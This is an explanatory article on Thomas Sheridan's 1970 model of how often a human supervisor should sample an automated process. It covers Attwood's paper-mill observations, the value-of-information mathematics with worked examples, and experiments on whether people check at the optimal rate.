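# Sheridan's supervisory sampling model: how often a person should check an automated system

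## What does it mean to supervise an automated system by sampling?

Sheridan's supervisory sampling model calculates how long the person in charge of a process should wait between looks at it. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in 1970. He assumed that every look carries a penalty, that what the supervisor learns becomes less useful as conditions change, and that the supervisor resets the controls after each look as well as the information allows. A supervisor who looks too often loses more by looking than they gain from better settings, while one who looks too seldom leaves the controls set for conditions that have passed. The model is used to find the interval that gives the best net result.

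### A paper machine weighed every half hour

Paper mills in the 1960s had a simple form of this problem. Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, described three paper machines whose operators he had watched and interviewed for the paper company Bowaters. The operator in charge, called the machineman, was responsible for the paper's weight per unit area. He controlled it with a valve, the stuffgate, which set how much thick pulp flowed onto the machine. The machine supplied all the power and ran on its own between his adjustments. His main difficulty was knowing what was coming off it. He found out about every half hour, when a full reel came off and a colleague weighed five pieces from across the sheet.

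Each of those weighings is a sample, or check, meaning one look at the state of the process. The time between samples is the sampling interval, T. On these machines T was about half an hour because of how long a reel took to fill, not because anyone had chosen it.

One of the three machines also had a beta-gauge, an instrument that continuously measures the weight of the moving sheet, so its machineman could in principle have watched all the time. But the weight wandered by 2 or 3 per cent over two or three minutes, and the gauge displayed an average over only five seconds. To tell a real drift from a brief fluctuation, he would have had to stand there and average several minutes of readings by eye. The valve was also round the back of the machine, away from the gauge. The burden that one check places on the supervisor, including other work left undone, is called the sampling cost. Attwood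 found that the men made little or no use of the gauge, but he suspected this was partly because it measured the sheet before coating. Nobody was responsible for that weight, since the machineman answered for the total and a second man for the coating. The neglected gauge is therefore only weak evidence that continuous watching is too burdensome, though it is better evidence that people can have a continuous display in front of them and still rarely look at it.

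When the schedule called for a different weight of paper, the machineman moved the valve by an amount he remembered from earlier changes. These amounts differed materially from man to man, and after a major change several reels fell outside the permitted tolerance of about 5 per cent either way. Without any weighing, a bad first setting would have gone uncorrected for the whole order.

How long a supervisor can safely wait between checks depends on how fast the process changes. Engineers express this speed as bandwidth, the highest frequency at which a signal varies appreciably. Attwood's working rule is that correcting a variation requires at least two samples in each of its cycles. With data every half hour, neither an operator nor an automatic controller can correct variations that complete a cycle in less than an hour. The two-minute wobble is therefore far too fast to correct. It can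 also do harm, because a weighing that happens to catch the wobble at its peak looks just like a drift that needs correcting.

A look is worth the value of the information it provides, which is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing something before making it. The men on one machine eventually told Attwood that, when the target was 14 lb (paper-makers quote the weight of a standard batch of sheets), they would open the valve if the reading fell to 13.8 and close it if the reading rose to 14.4. A reading of 14.1 would leave the valve where it was, so that weighing would not have improved the decision. Because the machineman can't know the reading beforehand, the value of a weighing depends on the chance that the result will make him move the valve, and on how much better the paper will be if he does. That chance is small just after a good reading and grows as the process has time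 to drift, so the next look becomes more valuable the longer he puts it off.

All this assumes that the supervisor uses the reading well, and in the mills he often did not. Attwood traced one night on which the schedule called for a drop from 22.9 to 21.3 lb at 22:20. The evening-shift man had not touched the valve for three hours, although the paper ran steadily 0.3 lb heavy. The night man took over at 22:00 and within five minutes closed the valve considerably. The reel at 22:20 weighed 22.6 lb, so he closed it further. The next reel was exactly right, but the one after that was too light at 20.2 lb. He opened the valve in two steps, and the following reel was too heavy at 22.1 lb. The weight swung back and forth until four in the morning, when the valve was back exactly where he had first put it.

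The trouble was the lag between adjusting the valve and seeing the full effect on the weight. After a typical valve change, the weight at the end of the machine stayed the same for about three minutes, then moved towards its new value with a time constant of about 20 minutes (the time it takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance). On those figures, less than half of the first adjustment had taken effect by the 22:20 weighing, and the night man corrected an error that the first adjustment was already removing.

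Attwood reproduced the effect in a laboratory. He adapted a task devised by Edward Crossman, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, in which people had easily sent a slow process into oscillation. In Attwood's version, they had to bring a stream of heated water from, say, 40°C to 55°C, and a change of heat took a few minutes to show on the thermometer. Subjects who could adjust the heater whenever they liked did so far too often and by too much. Attwood then let a fresh group adjust it only once every five minutes, and most of them got the temperature under control on the first attempt. He showed traces from representative subjects rather than averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The rule also limited only adjustments, and subjects could still watch the thermometer continuously. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning that intervening more often can make control worse.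 When Attwood presented the work, one audience member defended the evening-shift man on the ground that he had learned how unreliable his readings were and so left the process alone.

Sheridan leaves this difficulty out of his model. His supervisor makes the best possible use of every sample and decides only when to take the next one.

### Three strategies

Sheridan compared three ways of running a process. In the first, the supervisor sets the controls once, based on what conditions are usually like, and never checks the process. This takes no attention, but the setting suits the average case and is nearly always off by some amount.

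Alternatively, the supervisor can watch continuously and adjust the controls with every change. No strategy produces better settings, and if looking had no drawback, the supervisor would have no reason to do anything else. But continuous watching amounts to an unlimited number of looks, and if each has even a small drawback, together they outweigh the benefit of any setting.

The remaining strategy is to look at intervals, reset the controls each time, and leave them alone in between. The controls fit the conditions as well as they can just after a look, and the fit worsens as conditions change. Eventually the old reading is no better a guide to the present than general knowledge, and until the next look the supervisor is no better off than someone who never looked. Lengthening the interval T adds to this stale time, while halving it doubles the cost of looking per hour.

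Continuous watching and never looking are the two extremes of this third strategy, where T is zero and infinite, respectively. Choosing how often to look therefore includes deciding whether to look at all. If the drawbacks of a single look would outweigh any possible benefit, the best interval is infinite, and the supervisor should set the controls from general knowledge and do something else. To calculate T, Sheridan used preposterior analysis, a decision-theory technique for working out, before making an observation, how well one can expect to do by acting on it.

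The machineman used a bit of each strategy. He made the first move on a new order from memory, corrected it using the half-hourly weighings, and on one machine could have used the gauge. But he weighed finished paper, the machine's output, and reasoned backwards to the valve, whereas Sheridan's supervisor samples the input, the changing condition that the controls have to match. A closer example would be a power station operator who looks up the current demand for electricity, sets the output to meet it, and then has to decide how long to rely on that figure.

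### From remote arms to supervisors

Sheridan came to the question through remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) reported an experiment on how long a simple handling task takes when signals between the operator and the arm are delayed. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, one can predict this time from measures of performance that do not depend on the delay. The practical interest was in space operations. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a person on Earth steering an arm there by eye always sees an out-of-date picture. One safe way to work is to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see where the arm has ended up. This is a kind of sampling, although the interval depends on the distance rather than on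 the demands of paying attention.

Four years later William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed working around the delay by giving the remote unit its own computer, which could make limited decisions on the spot while a person on Earth supervised it. The unit could stop short of a collision or tighten its grip on a slipping object without waiting for instructions. This would help even without a delay, because some of these reactions have to be faster than a distant person can manage. In 1969 they presented this work at a conference for artificial intelligence researchers. *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969) treated the arm and its computer as one machine under a person's control. Elsewhere at MIT, the Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft. The astronauts keyed in a program, watched the display while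 the computer flew, and could step in.

An operator who must steer a mechanical arm continuously doesn't have to decide how often to check it. Once the arm can work by itself for a while, the operator can do other things and must choose how often to come back. The 1970 paper treated that choice in general terms. *Supervisory sampling and control* (1972), which Sheridan and his colleague William Rouse presented at a 1971 conference on manual control, defined a process supervisor as someone who decides when to sample the input to the process and what value to give the control. The supervisor makes both choices to get the best result from a value function, a formula that scores each combination of sampling interval, control setting and state of the process.

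### Which part of supervision the model covers

Supervising by sampling is a narrower job than the phrase "supervisory control" usually suggests. In general, supervisory control means that a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it from time to time and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, described the person's role as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. They also gave a stricter definition, which requires the computer itself to close a control loop by sensing the state of the task, comparing it with what the person asked for, and acting on the difference. In a looser form, the computer turns a person's commands into detailed actions and processes data for display, without reporting back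 to the person at once.

Sheridan's sampling model covers the monitoring and adjusting. It leaves out initiating, because the value function already fixes the supervisor's goal and the calculation includes no step for reconsidering it. The model does not require a computer. Attwood's machineman had no automatic controller and would not meet the strict definition, but he faced the same choice of how often to check. The model also leaves out much of what a supervisor does. Fourteen years after it appeared, Sheridan and Hennessy reported the workshop's conclusion that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate.

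The model's most important omission is breakdowns. Sheridan's supervisor checks because the input keeps changing, and the model assumes that a new control setting has its intended effect. It does not cover checking whether the automation still works. On one of the paper machines, a machineman who was asked to raise the weight by 2 lb turned the handwheel by the right amount, but the weight stayed the same because slack in the mechanism had kept the valve stem from moving. A supervisor with perfect knowledge of the input would still not have known that the valve stem had failed to move.

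Tracking a changing input also differs from looking for a fault. An input such as electricity demand changes constantly, moving both away from its last observed value and back toward it, and every look gives the supervisor a fresh value to act on. A fault starts at an unknown time and persists, doing damage, until somebody finds it. Most checks for a fault find nothing, and a check can miss a fault that is there. To decide how often to check, a supervisor needs to know how often faults occur and how much harm they do per hour undetected. The 1970 model includes neither quantity, but inspection models, which maintenance engineers developed separately, account for both.

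Within its limits, the question applies well beyond machinery. Crossman, whose laboratory task Attwood had borrowed, observed in 1971 that managers at higher levels of an organisation sample at longer intervals than those below them. Attwood described a paper company as having goals within goals: the company turns wood into paper that fills its orders at the least cost, the mill turns pulp into reels, and the machine turns pulp into a sheet of a given weight. The weight of the sheet can go wrong in half an hour. How well the company is using its capital changes much more slowly and takes much more work to find out. In Sheridan's model, both differences make the best interval longer, which may explain the pattern Crossman observed. The pattern does not prove that managers have found the best interval, since their reports may arrive monthly for the same sort of reason that the machineman's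 arrived at every change of reel.

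## How does Sheridan's model find the best interval between checks?

In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) looked for the interval between samples that gives the highest earnings over time after subtracting the cost of sampling. The calculation uses four quantities. The input, x, is the changing condition that the supervisor has to match, such as the demand for electricity. The control setting, y, is what the supervisor chooses in response. The payoff rate, V(x, y), is what the process earns per hour with that input and setting. The sampling cost, C, is the cost of one sample. The supervisor knows how the input usually behaves but must sample to learn its current value.

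### What a look is worth before anyone takes it

Take a power station where demand is high half the time and low the other half, and where the operator can set the output to high or low. Suppose that the station earns these amounts per hour:

| | Demand high | Demand low |
|---|---|---|
| Output high | $100 | $60 |
| Output low | $20 | $100 |

An operator who never looks has to pick one setting and keep it. High output earns $80 an hour on average and low output earns $60, so the operator should choose high. The $80 is the value with no sampling:

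V1 = max over y of E[V(x, y)]

Here E is the average over all possible inputs, weighted by how likely each one is, and "max over y" means choosing the setting with the best result.

An operator who always knew the demand, at no cost, would match it every time and earn $100 an hour. This is the value with perfect information:

V2 = E[max over y of V(x, y)]

The two formulas contain the same operations in the opposite order. For V1, the operator chooses one setting before seeing the input, while for V2 the operator sees each input before choosing a setting. V2 can never be lower than V1, because the operator can ignore the extra information. The difference between them, $20 an hour here, is the most that checking could add.

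A single look gives something in between. Suppose that demand tends to persist, so that the chance of its being in the same state is 79 per cent an hour after a look and 67 per cent after two hours, and eventually falls to 50 per cent. If the operator saw high demand an hour ago and has kept the output high, the station can expect to be earning about $92 an hour by now. If the operator saw low demand and set the output low, the figure is about $83. The two readings are equally likely, so an hour after a look whose result nobody yet knows, the station can expect to earn about $87 an hour. As a general formula:

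V3(t) = the average, over all possible readings, of max over y of E[V(x, y), given that reading and its age t]

Sheridan based his procedure on preposterior analysis. In statistics, "posterior" beliefs are those a person holds after an observation. The operator can't know beforehand what they will believe after looking, but they can list the possible readings, work out the best response to each, and average the results, weighted by how likely each reading is. They can do all this before deciding whether to look.

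The same reasoning applies to ordinary statistical surveys. *Meeting 12*, a set of Linköping University course slides on the value of information, defines the expected net gain from a sample of n observations as the expected value of its information minus the cost of collecting it. The best n maximizes this gain. Sheridan's problem involves the same subtraction, but his supervisor's information goes out of date, so the supervisor has to decide how soon to check again.

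Just after a look, V3 equals V2, and as the reading ages V3 falls towards V1. In the power station it reaches V1 after two hours, even though demand is still 67 per cent likely to be what it was. If the operator saw low demand two hours ago, the low and high settings now have the same expected payoff, about $73 an hour, because too little output costs so much more than too much. From then on, the operator should set the output high whatever the reading was, so the reading has no value even though it still contains some information about demand.

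The operator who saw low demand should therefore turn the output back up after two hours, without looking again. V3 accounts for such adjustments because it uses the best setting given the reading and its age.

### How long to wait

To compare intervals, the supervisor averages V3 over the time between one look and the next and then subtracts the cost of looking per hour:

Net payoff rate = (1/T) × ∫ V3(t) dt − C/T

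The integral from t = 0 to t = T adds up the earnings between two looks. T* is the interval that maximizes the net rate. If each look at the demand costs $5, the operator of the power station should look about every 55 minutes. The station then earns a net $88 an hour, compared with $80 if the operator never looks.

The supervisor should check again at T*, when the current rate of earnings, V3, has fallen to the long-run net average. Waiting another minute adds a minute of earnings at rate V3, which raises the average only while V3 is above it and lowers it after that. In the power station, T* comes when expected earnings have dropped to about $88 an hour. The old reading would still be slightly useful for another hour, but by then a new one is already worth its cost.

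Whether the operator should look at all depends on the total benefit of one reading over the time it stays useful. For the power station, the amount by which V3 exceeds V1 adds up to about $16 over the two hours. If a look costs more than that, no interval can recover the expense, and the operator should leave the output high and do something else.

### A process that keeps drifting

Most inputs can take many values, and a supervisor's setting is rarely exactly right. For this case, Sheridan and Rouse's experiment used a payoff that added the average cost of sampling to the mean squared difference between the input and the control. Because the difference is squared, an error of 2 units adds four times as much to the total as an error of 1.

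It also makes the calculation much easier. The best setting is the supervisor's average estimate of the input, and the expected loss is proportional to the variance, so the supervisor only needs to know how the variance grows after a look. The variance here is the average squared distance between that estimate and the true input.

Suppose that an error of e units costs $2 × e² per hour, that the variance grows by 0.5 for every hour since the last look, and that a check costs $8. Right after a check the variance is zero and the process loses nothing. An hour later the variance is 0.5 and the process is losing $1 an hour. After two hours the loss is $2 an hour, and so on. Over an interval of T hours the loss climbs steadily from zero to T dollars an hour, with an average of T/2. Checking costs another 8/T:

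Total cost per hour = T/2 + 8/T

With a check every 4 hours, errors cost $2 an hour and checks cost $2 an hour, for a total of $4 an hour. Checking every 2 hours halves the cost of errors but doubles the cost of checks, which raises the total to $5. Checking every 8 hours also costs $5, of which $4 is for errors.

In general, if k is the hourly cost of one squared unit of error and r is the hourly growth in variance, the total is krT/2 + C/T. This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

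T* = √(2C / (kr))

In the example, the best interval is the square root of (2 × 8)/(2 × 0.5), or 4 hours. Because of the square root, the interval changes less than proportionally when the other quantities change. If a check costs four times as much, the supervisor should check half as often. If the input drifts four times as fast, the supervisor should check twice as often.

Because of the square root, moderate mistakes also add little to the cost. A supervisor who thinks the input drifts twice as fast as it does will check about every 2 hours 50 minutes and pay 6 per cent more than necessary. Overestimating the drift by a factor of four leads to checks every 2 hours and costs 25 per cent more. Larger mistakes cost much more, and checking every hour or every 16 hours would cost $8.50 an hour, more than twice the minimum. But anywhere between 3 and 6 hours, the supervisor loses at most 33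 cents an hour. Such small differences make the best interval hard to learn by trial and error, which may be why people in experiments sometimes fail to find it.

These figures depend on how the input drifts. They assume that its variance grows in proportion to time, which means that each hour's change is unrelated to the last. Many physical quantities instead tend to keep moving in the same direction. If the temperature of a tank has been rising for ten minutes, it will probably rise for another minute. Sheridan and Rouse passed random noise through a second-order filter, which can produce a smooth signal of this sort.

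When a supervisor sees only the current value of a smooth input and not its direction, the likely error at first grows roughly in proportion to time, so the variance grows with the square of time. Suppose the variance is t²/8, which again makes it 2 after four hours. The best interval is then about 3.6 hours, and the total cost is $3.30 an hour. Choosing the wrong interval adds more to the cost than before, particularly when checks are too late. Halving the best interval adds 42 per cent, and doubling it adds 67 per cent.

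### A process that drifts only so far

An input that keeps drifting can end up any distance from where it started, so the loss from a control that nobody resets grows without limit, and a check is eventually worth making however expensive it is. Most real inputs stay within a range, though. A town's demand for electricity goes up and down, but someone who has not looked for a month still knows roughly what it is.

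A common way to describe this is to let the variance t hours after a look be:

A × (1 − exp(−bt))

The term exp(−bt) starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so the variance starts at zero and levels off at A, the uncertainty of someone who knows only how the input usually behaves. The larger b is, the faster the information goes out of date. With A = 5 and b = 0.1 per hour, the variance at first grows by 0.5 an hour, as in the first drifting example. Its growth then slows, so after ten hours it is about 3.2, whereas steady growth would have taken it to 5, and it never goes above 5.

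Averaging this over the interval and adding the cost of checks gives:

Total cost per hour = kA × [1 − (1 − exp(−bT)) / (bT)] + C/T

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when:

(1 + bT) × exp(−bT) = 1 − bC/(kA)

T* has no simple formula, but it is easy to find by trying values. With k = $2 and C = $8 as before, the right-hand side is 0.92. The left-hand side is about 0.94 at 4 hours and 0.91 at 5 hours. It equals 0.92 at about 4.7 hours, where the total cost is $3.72 an hour. The interval is a little longer than 4 hours because uncertainty grows more slowly as time passes, so a late check does less harm.

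A supervisor who never checks this process loses kA, or $10 an hour. A check saves that full amount at first, but the saving shrinks by about a tenth every hour. If the supervisor never checks again, the savings from that one check total kA/b, or $100. A check that costs $100 or more is therefore never worth making. The equation agrees, because when C is $100 its right-hand side is zero, while its left-hand side stays above zero at every finite T.

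The two kinds of drift lead to nearly the same advice for cheap checks and very different advice for expensive ones:

| Cost of a check | Best interval if uncertainty keeps growing | Best interval if it levels off | Total cost per hour if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours | $1.40 |
| $8 | 4.0 hours | 4.7 hours | $3.70 |
| $20 | 6.3 hours | 8.2 hours | $5.60 |
| $50 | 10.0 hours | 16.8 hours | $8.10 |
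| $80 | 12.6 hours | 29.9 hours | $9.50 |
| $100 | 14.1 hours | Never check | $10.00 |

If each check costs $80, a supervisor who wrongly believes that uncertainty will keep growing would check every 12.6 hours. That costs about $10.65 an hour, more than never checking. The square-root rule is therefore safe when a check costs little compared with what one reading can save, but becomes misleading as the two amounts get closer.

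The levelling off also limits the cost of checking too rarely, but not the cost of checking too often. If each check costs $8, a supervisor who checks once a day pays about $6.50 an hour, and one who never checks pays $10. A supervisor who checks more than once every 50 minutes or so pays more than $10. This holds only because the harm from not checking has a limit, so a fault that keeps doing damage until somebody finds it needs a different calculation.

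A faster-changing input does not always call for more frequent checks. With A at 5 and a check costing $20, the best interval shortens from 8.2 hours when b is 0.1 to 6.9 hours at 0.2 and 6.7 hours at 0.3, where a higher b means a faster process. It then lengthens to 7.5 hours at 0.4, and once b reaches 0.5 the supervisor should stop checking. Faster change makes the old reading stale sooner, which favors checking sooner, but it also shortens the useful life of the new reading, whose total value falls from $100 to $20 as b rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Attwood's rule of two samples per cycle gives the sampling rate needed to correct a variation at all, but it doesn't address whether the correction is worth the cost of the samples.

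The figures for this process also assume that the supervisor keeps adjusting the control between checks. If the input averages 50 and the supervisor has just read 53, the best setting is 53 at first, but it moves back towards 50 as the reading ages and is about 51.5 after 14 hours. Leaving the control at 53 is better on average than fixing it at 50 for about the first 14 hours. After that it is worse, and in the long run it costs $20 an hour, twice as much as never checking and keeping the control at 50.

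At the best interval, 4.7 hours, moving the control back toward the average between checks saves little. The total cost is $3.72 an hour with these adjustments and $3.88 if the control stays exactly at the reading. Sheridan's supervisor resets the controls with each sample. If they can't be adjusted at any other time, the best setting is slightly closer to the average than the reading, and the cost is $3.76 an hour. When checks are days apart, the supervisor needs either a schedule for moving the control back or a first setting much closer to the average.

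### When the assumptions fail

The calculation so far applies to a supervisor who knows how the input behaves and how much harm errors do, reads the input perfectly, corrects the control immediately, and looks after only one process. Some departures from these conditions disrupt the calculation more than others.

A wrong estimate of how fast the input drifts does little harm by itself, because the square root in the formula reduces its effect on the best interval. The greater difficulty is that a supervisor who checks rarely can't see what happens between checks. Someone who looks every four hours has no direct evidence of changes that come and go within an hour, and so may never discover that checking more often would be worthwhile.

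Nason, Powell and colleagues studied a similar problem in official statistics, where an agency has a long series of, say, quarterly figures and wants to know whether monthly ones would be worth the extra expense. They combined the historical series and the costs with a small amount of pilot data collected at the faster rate. A supervisor could do the same by checking very often for a day or two before settling on an interval. Those extra checks would be wasteful in Sheridan's model, which assumes the supervisor already knows how the input behaves.

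The input's behaviour may also change. Linköping University describes sequential sampling as taking one observation at a time and deciding after each whether to take another. A supervisor could similarly choose each interval based on the last reading. This would not help in the examples with squared errors, because the reading changes the supervisor's estimate of the input but not how fast that estimate goes out of date. But if demand has just jumped much further than usual, the supervisor may reasonably suspect that a more unsettled period has begun and check again sooner.

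The best interval depends only on the ratio between the cost of a check and the cost of errors, so a supervisor doesn't need to know the two costs separately. Misjudging this ratio by a factor of two has the same small effect as misjudging the drift by a factor of two.

Getting the form of the payoff wrong can matter more. A paper mill, for example, has a tolerance within which slightly heavy paper may be just as acceptable as paper of exactly the right weight. If errors of up to 2 units in the earlier example of a drifting input cost nothing, and larger errors cost a flat $8 an hour, the best interval with $8 checks is about 6.6 hours instead of 4. The interval is longer because the first few hours after a check cost almost nothing. The chance that the error has passed 2 units is less than half a per cent after one hour and 16 per cent after four.

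Real readings usually contain some error, or noise. The likely effect of this noise on the best interval between checks depends on what the supervisor does with earlier readings.

If each reading in the earlier example with squared errors, steady drift and $8 checks has an error with a variance of 1, a supervisor who relies only on the latest reading starts every interval with a variance of 1 instead of zero. This adds $2 an hour to the cost of any interval, whatever its length. The best interval is therefore still 4 hours, but its total cost rises from $4 to $6 an hour.

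A better supervisor combines each new reading with what earlier ones suggested, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Frequent checks then have a second benefit, because the noise in successive readings tends to average out. The best interval shortens to about 3.7 hours, and the cost is about $5.45. If the noise has a variance of 9, the best interval is about 2.3 hours and the cost is about $10, compared with $22 for a supervisor who trusts each reading completely and checks every 4 hours.

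Noise can also be a reason to stop checking. For the process whose uncertainty levels off at 5, a perfect reading was worth $100 over its lifetime. A reading with a noise variance of 5 is only as informative as the supervisor's general knowledge, and combining the two halves the uncertainty. That reading is worth $50, and further readings soon after it are each worth less. Noisy instruments therefore justify more checks when each check costs little, but can make checking not worthwhile when each costs a lot. This analysis covers errors in measuring a quantity, and checks that overlook a fault need separate treatment.

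**Slow correction.** Suppose a new setting takes an hour to have any effect. By then, the reading it was based on is an hour old. With steady drift, this delay adds $1 an hour to the cost in the example, but the best interval is still 4 hours because checking more often can't make the control respond any faster.

When uncertainty levels off, a delay lengthens the best interval. A reading loses part of its value before the supervisor can benefit from it, so each check is worth less. With a delay of ten hours, the maximum value of a reading falls from $100 to about $37, and the best interval for an $8 check rises from 4.7 to 8.7 hours. In this case, it is better to check a sluggish process less often, even though the natural reaction is to watch it more closely.

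These results apply to a supervisor who reads the input and can work out the right setting from it. One who reads the output, as the machineman did, also has to remember which corrections have not yet shown up in it. Attwood found that machinemen often took a sample three or four minutes after moving the valve, before the move had taken full effect. Such a sample takes as much effort as any other, but it may lead the machineman to make the paper worse unless he allows for the rest of the change. In Sheridan's model, a sample never has a negative value, because the supervisor always interprets the reading correctly.

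MacGregor (1976), in *Optimal Choice of the Sampling Interval for Discrete Process Control*, asked how often to sample a process that responds gradually and is subject to random disturbances, when the goal is to keep its output near a fixed target. This is closer to the machineman's problem. His analysis covers systems with one input and one output, sampled at equal intervals, and assumes that the engineer already has a mathematical model of both the response and the disturbances. It therefore relaxes Sheridan's assumption of instant correction but still requires the supervisor to know the statistics.

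The cost of a check, C, has been constant in every example so far, but in practice it often varies during the day. If a check costs $8 in a quiet hour and $30 in a busy one, the supervisor can do better than any fixed interval by checking shortly before the busy period starts.

When a person supervises two processes, the loss from checking the first includes whatever the second loses in the meantime. That amount depends on how long ago the supervisor last checked the second process, so the two intervals have to be chosen together.

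## Do people check as often as the model says they should?

In the first experiment to test whether people check at the model's optimal rate, Sheridan and Rouse asked four men to predict a randomly varying signal and charged them for each update on its true value. The men checked too often, except where the optimal interval between checks was already short.

The signal was the smooth, filtered noise described earlier. Each man's score combined penalties for his updates and his errors, so a lower score was better. There was no time pressure, so the penalty for updating was the only reason to skip an update. One of the four men had learned the optimal strategy beforehand, so only three had to find it themselves.

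In experiment I, each man chose how long to wait between updates. In experiment II, Sheridan and Rouse set the interval, and each man only had to predict. A bad score in experiment I could come from a badly chosen interval, bad predictions or both, but in experiment II it could come only from bad predictions.

The men came closest to the optimum at an interval of 5, where the ratio of scores was 0.864. Since the score was a cost, the ratio is presumably the optimal score divided by the men's, which would mean the men scored about 16 per cent above the optimum even at this interval. They avoided long intervals, even when the optimal strategy called for one.

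### Straight lines and slow returns

The men also predicted badly, and in a consistent way. They extrapolated in straight lines, and their predictions returned to the signal's average too slowly.

An ideal predictor follows the signal's current direction for a short while, then moves the forecast back towards the average. Suppose such a signal averages 50, and the latest update shows it at 53 and rising by 1 an hour. If the signal typically changes course over several hours, the best forecast might be 53.9 after two hours, 53.7 after four and 52.3 after eight. Extending the current trend in a straight line would give 55, 57 and 61.

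Sheridan and Rouse measured such errors by finding the signal that each man's behaviour would have suited best and comparing its parameters with those of the real signal. The parameters of the fitted signal are often called the man's internal model.

The last section's example of a process whose uncertainty levels off shows how such a fit works. Ten hours after a reading of 53, the best setting is 51.8. A man who sets 52.5 is acting as if the input returned to its average at little more than a third of its real speed. That lower speed is his fitted value, and the gap between it and the real speed measures his error. The fit describes what he did, but he may not believe the input returns that slowly. He may just dislike moving far from the last number he saw.

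A mistaken belief that the signal is slow would not by itself make anyone check too often. If a check of that process costs $50, the best interval is 16.8 hours. A supervisor who thinks the input changes half as fast, but over the same range, would wait about 19.2 hours. One who thinks the uncertainty keeps growing forever would check every 10 hours. So a faulty internal model can make the interval too long or too short, depending on which part of the model is wrong.

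### Why a poor predictor should check sooner

People who predict badly may also check often because they notice that their forecasts go wrong after a while. They may not know why or how to fix them, so they look again before that happens. This can be the right choice, because the model's best interval assumes that a person makes ideal use of every reading, and the best interval is different for someone who doesn't.

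To see how different, take the smooth signal from the forecasting example, and suppose that a supervisor who never checks it loses $10 an hour. Let u be the number of hours since the last look divided by 4. As a fraction of the mean squared error from never checking, the two ways of predicting have these errors:

Ideal forecast: 1 − (1 + 2u + 2u²) × exp(−2u)

Straight line: 2 + u² − 2 × (1 + u + u²) × exp(−u)

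Both start at zero and are nearly equal at first. The ideal forecast's error then levels off at 1, because at worst the predictor falls back on the average. The straight line's error passes 1 after about 4.4 hours and is over 4 by eight hours. Averaging each error over the interval and adding the cost of checks gives the best interval for each predictor:

| Cost of a check | Ideal predictor's best interval | Ideal predictor's cost per hour | Straight-line predictor's best interval | Straight-line predictor's cost per hour |
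|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.9 hours | $0.73 | 1.7 hours | $0.80 |
| $20 | 5.8 hours | $5.57 | 3.8 hours | $7.18 |
| $40 | 9.1 hours | $8.32 | 4.7 hours | $11.84 |

With $20 checks, a straight-line predictor who copied the ideal predictor's interval would pay $9.15 an hour. Checking every 3.8 hours instead lowers this to $7.18, which recovers more than half of what the bad forecasts cost. That is the best interval for this person, but an experimenter who compared them with the ideal predictor would report that they checked 50% more often than they should.

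The pattern also resembles what Sheridan and Rouse found. When the penalty for checking is low and the best interval is short, a straight-line forecast is nearly as good as the ideal one, so both predictors should check at about the same rate. Their rates should differ only when the best interval is long.

But more checking doesn't always make up for poor prediction. If each check costs $40, the straight-line predictor's lowest possible cost is $11.84 an hour, compared with $10 for never checking. This person should either learn to forecast or leave the control at the average.

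Moray (1980), in *HUMAN INFORMATION PROCESSING AND SUPERVISORY CONTROL*, also concluded from the experiment and a further 1972 study by Rouse that poor prediction was the cause. He argued that the men fell short of the optimum because they used too little of the available information when they predicted. He found it more surprising that anyone in a laboratory came even fairly close. To do so, a person has to perform the task long enough to learn how the signal behaves and what the payoffs are, and people are poor at estimating how much a quantity varies.

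Rouse (1973), in *A Model of the Human in a Cognitive Prediction Task*, turned the idea into a working model of the predictor. His simulated person uses linear regression to learn how a signal moves, finding the weights on past values that would best have predicted the values that followed. The simulated person has a limited memory and makes slightly inaccurate observations, whereas an ideal learner would use every past reading exactly. A short memory could help explain the straight lines, since a few successive values of a smooth signal lie almost on a straight line, and the signal's return to its average shows only over a longer stretch.

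### Were they buying insurance?

The other proposed explanation was risk aversion. The model minimizes the average cost, but a person may accept a slightly higher average cost to avoid an occasional very bad result.

Checking early can provide this kind of insurance at little extra cost. In the example of steady drift with $8 checks, the best interval was 4 hours. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the error exceeds 3 units just before a check is then 3.4 per cent. Checking every 3 hours cuts that chance to 1.4 per cent and raises the average cost by only 4 per cent. Checking every 2 hours cuts it to 0.3 per cent, but costs 25 per cent more than checking every 4 hours.

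The modelling paper *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) addresses the same possibility by comparing a strategy that maximizes reward with one that maximizes information, for a decision-maker who can spend time either sampling or committing to a choice. If seeking information reduces risk, as the title indicates, a cautious person has a reason to sample more than the reward alone would justify. This makes risk aversion a reasonable motive for early checking, but it isn't evidence that Sheridan and Rouse's subjects had that motive.

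Poor prediction explains their results somewhat better than risk aversion does. The bad predictions appear in the data, while risk aversion is a guess about what the men wanted. If risk aversion were the only cause, the men should also have checked at least slightly too often at every interval, including the short ones. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because errors stay small when the best interval is short, so even a risk-averse person would have little reason to check more often.

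The two experiments can be combined into a better test. Experiment II shows how fast a man's predictions go wrong at each interval. One can use that to calculate the best interval for someone who predicts as he does, then compare it with the interval he chose in experiment I. If the two agree, poor prediction explains all of his extra checking. If he checked even sooner, he had some other reason as well. Alternatively, a computer could supply the ideal forecast and let the person choose only when to check, so that bad forecasting could not cause any remaining excess. Either test would need many more than four people, since people may well differ in both forecasting and caution.

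A third explanation is that people may settle on a middling interval and adjust it too little when conditions change, even if they forecast well and are not being cautious. They would then check too often when the best interval is long, but not when it is short. This habit would be easy to keep because moderate mistakes do so little harm.

### With and without a hand on the controls

The human-factors researcher Tarald Kvålseth ran further experiments in 1978 and 1979 that compared people with an optimal model over a wider range of conditions. He varied the cost ratio, which is the cost of looking relative to the cost of not looking, and the threshold beyond which the process counted as out of bounds. In one experiment people only monitored the process. In another they also had to correct it with discrete adjustments, using a display of the error.

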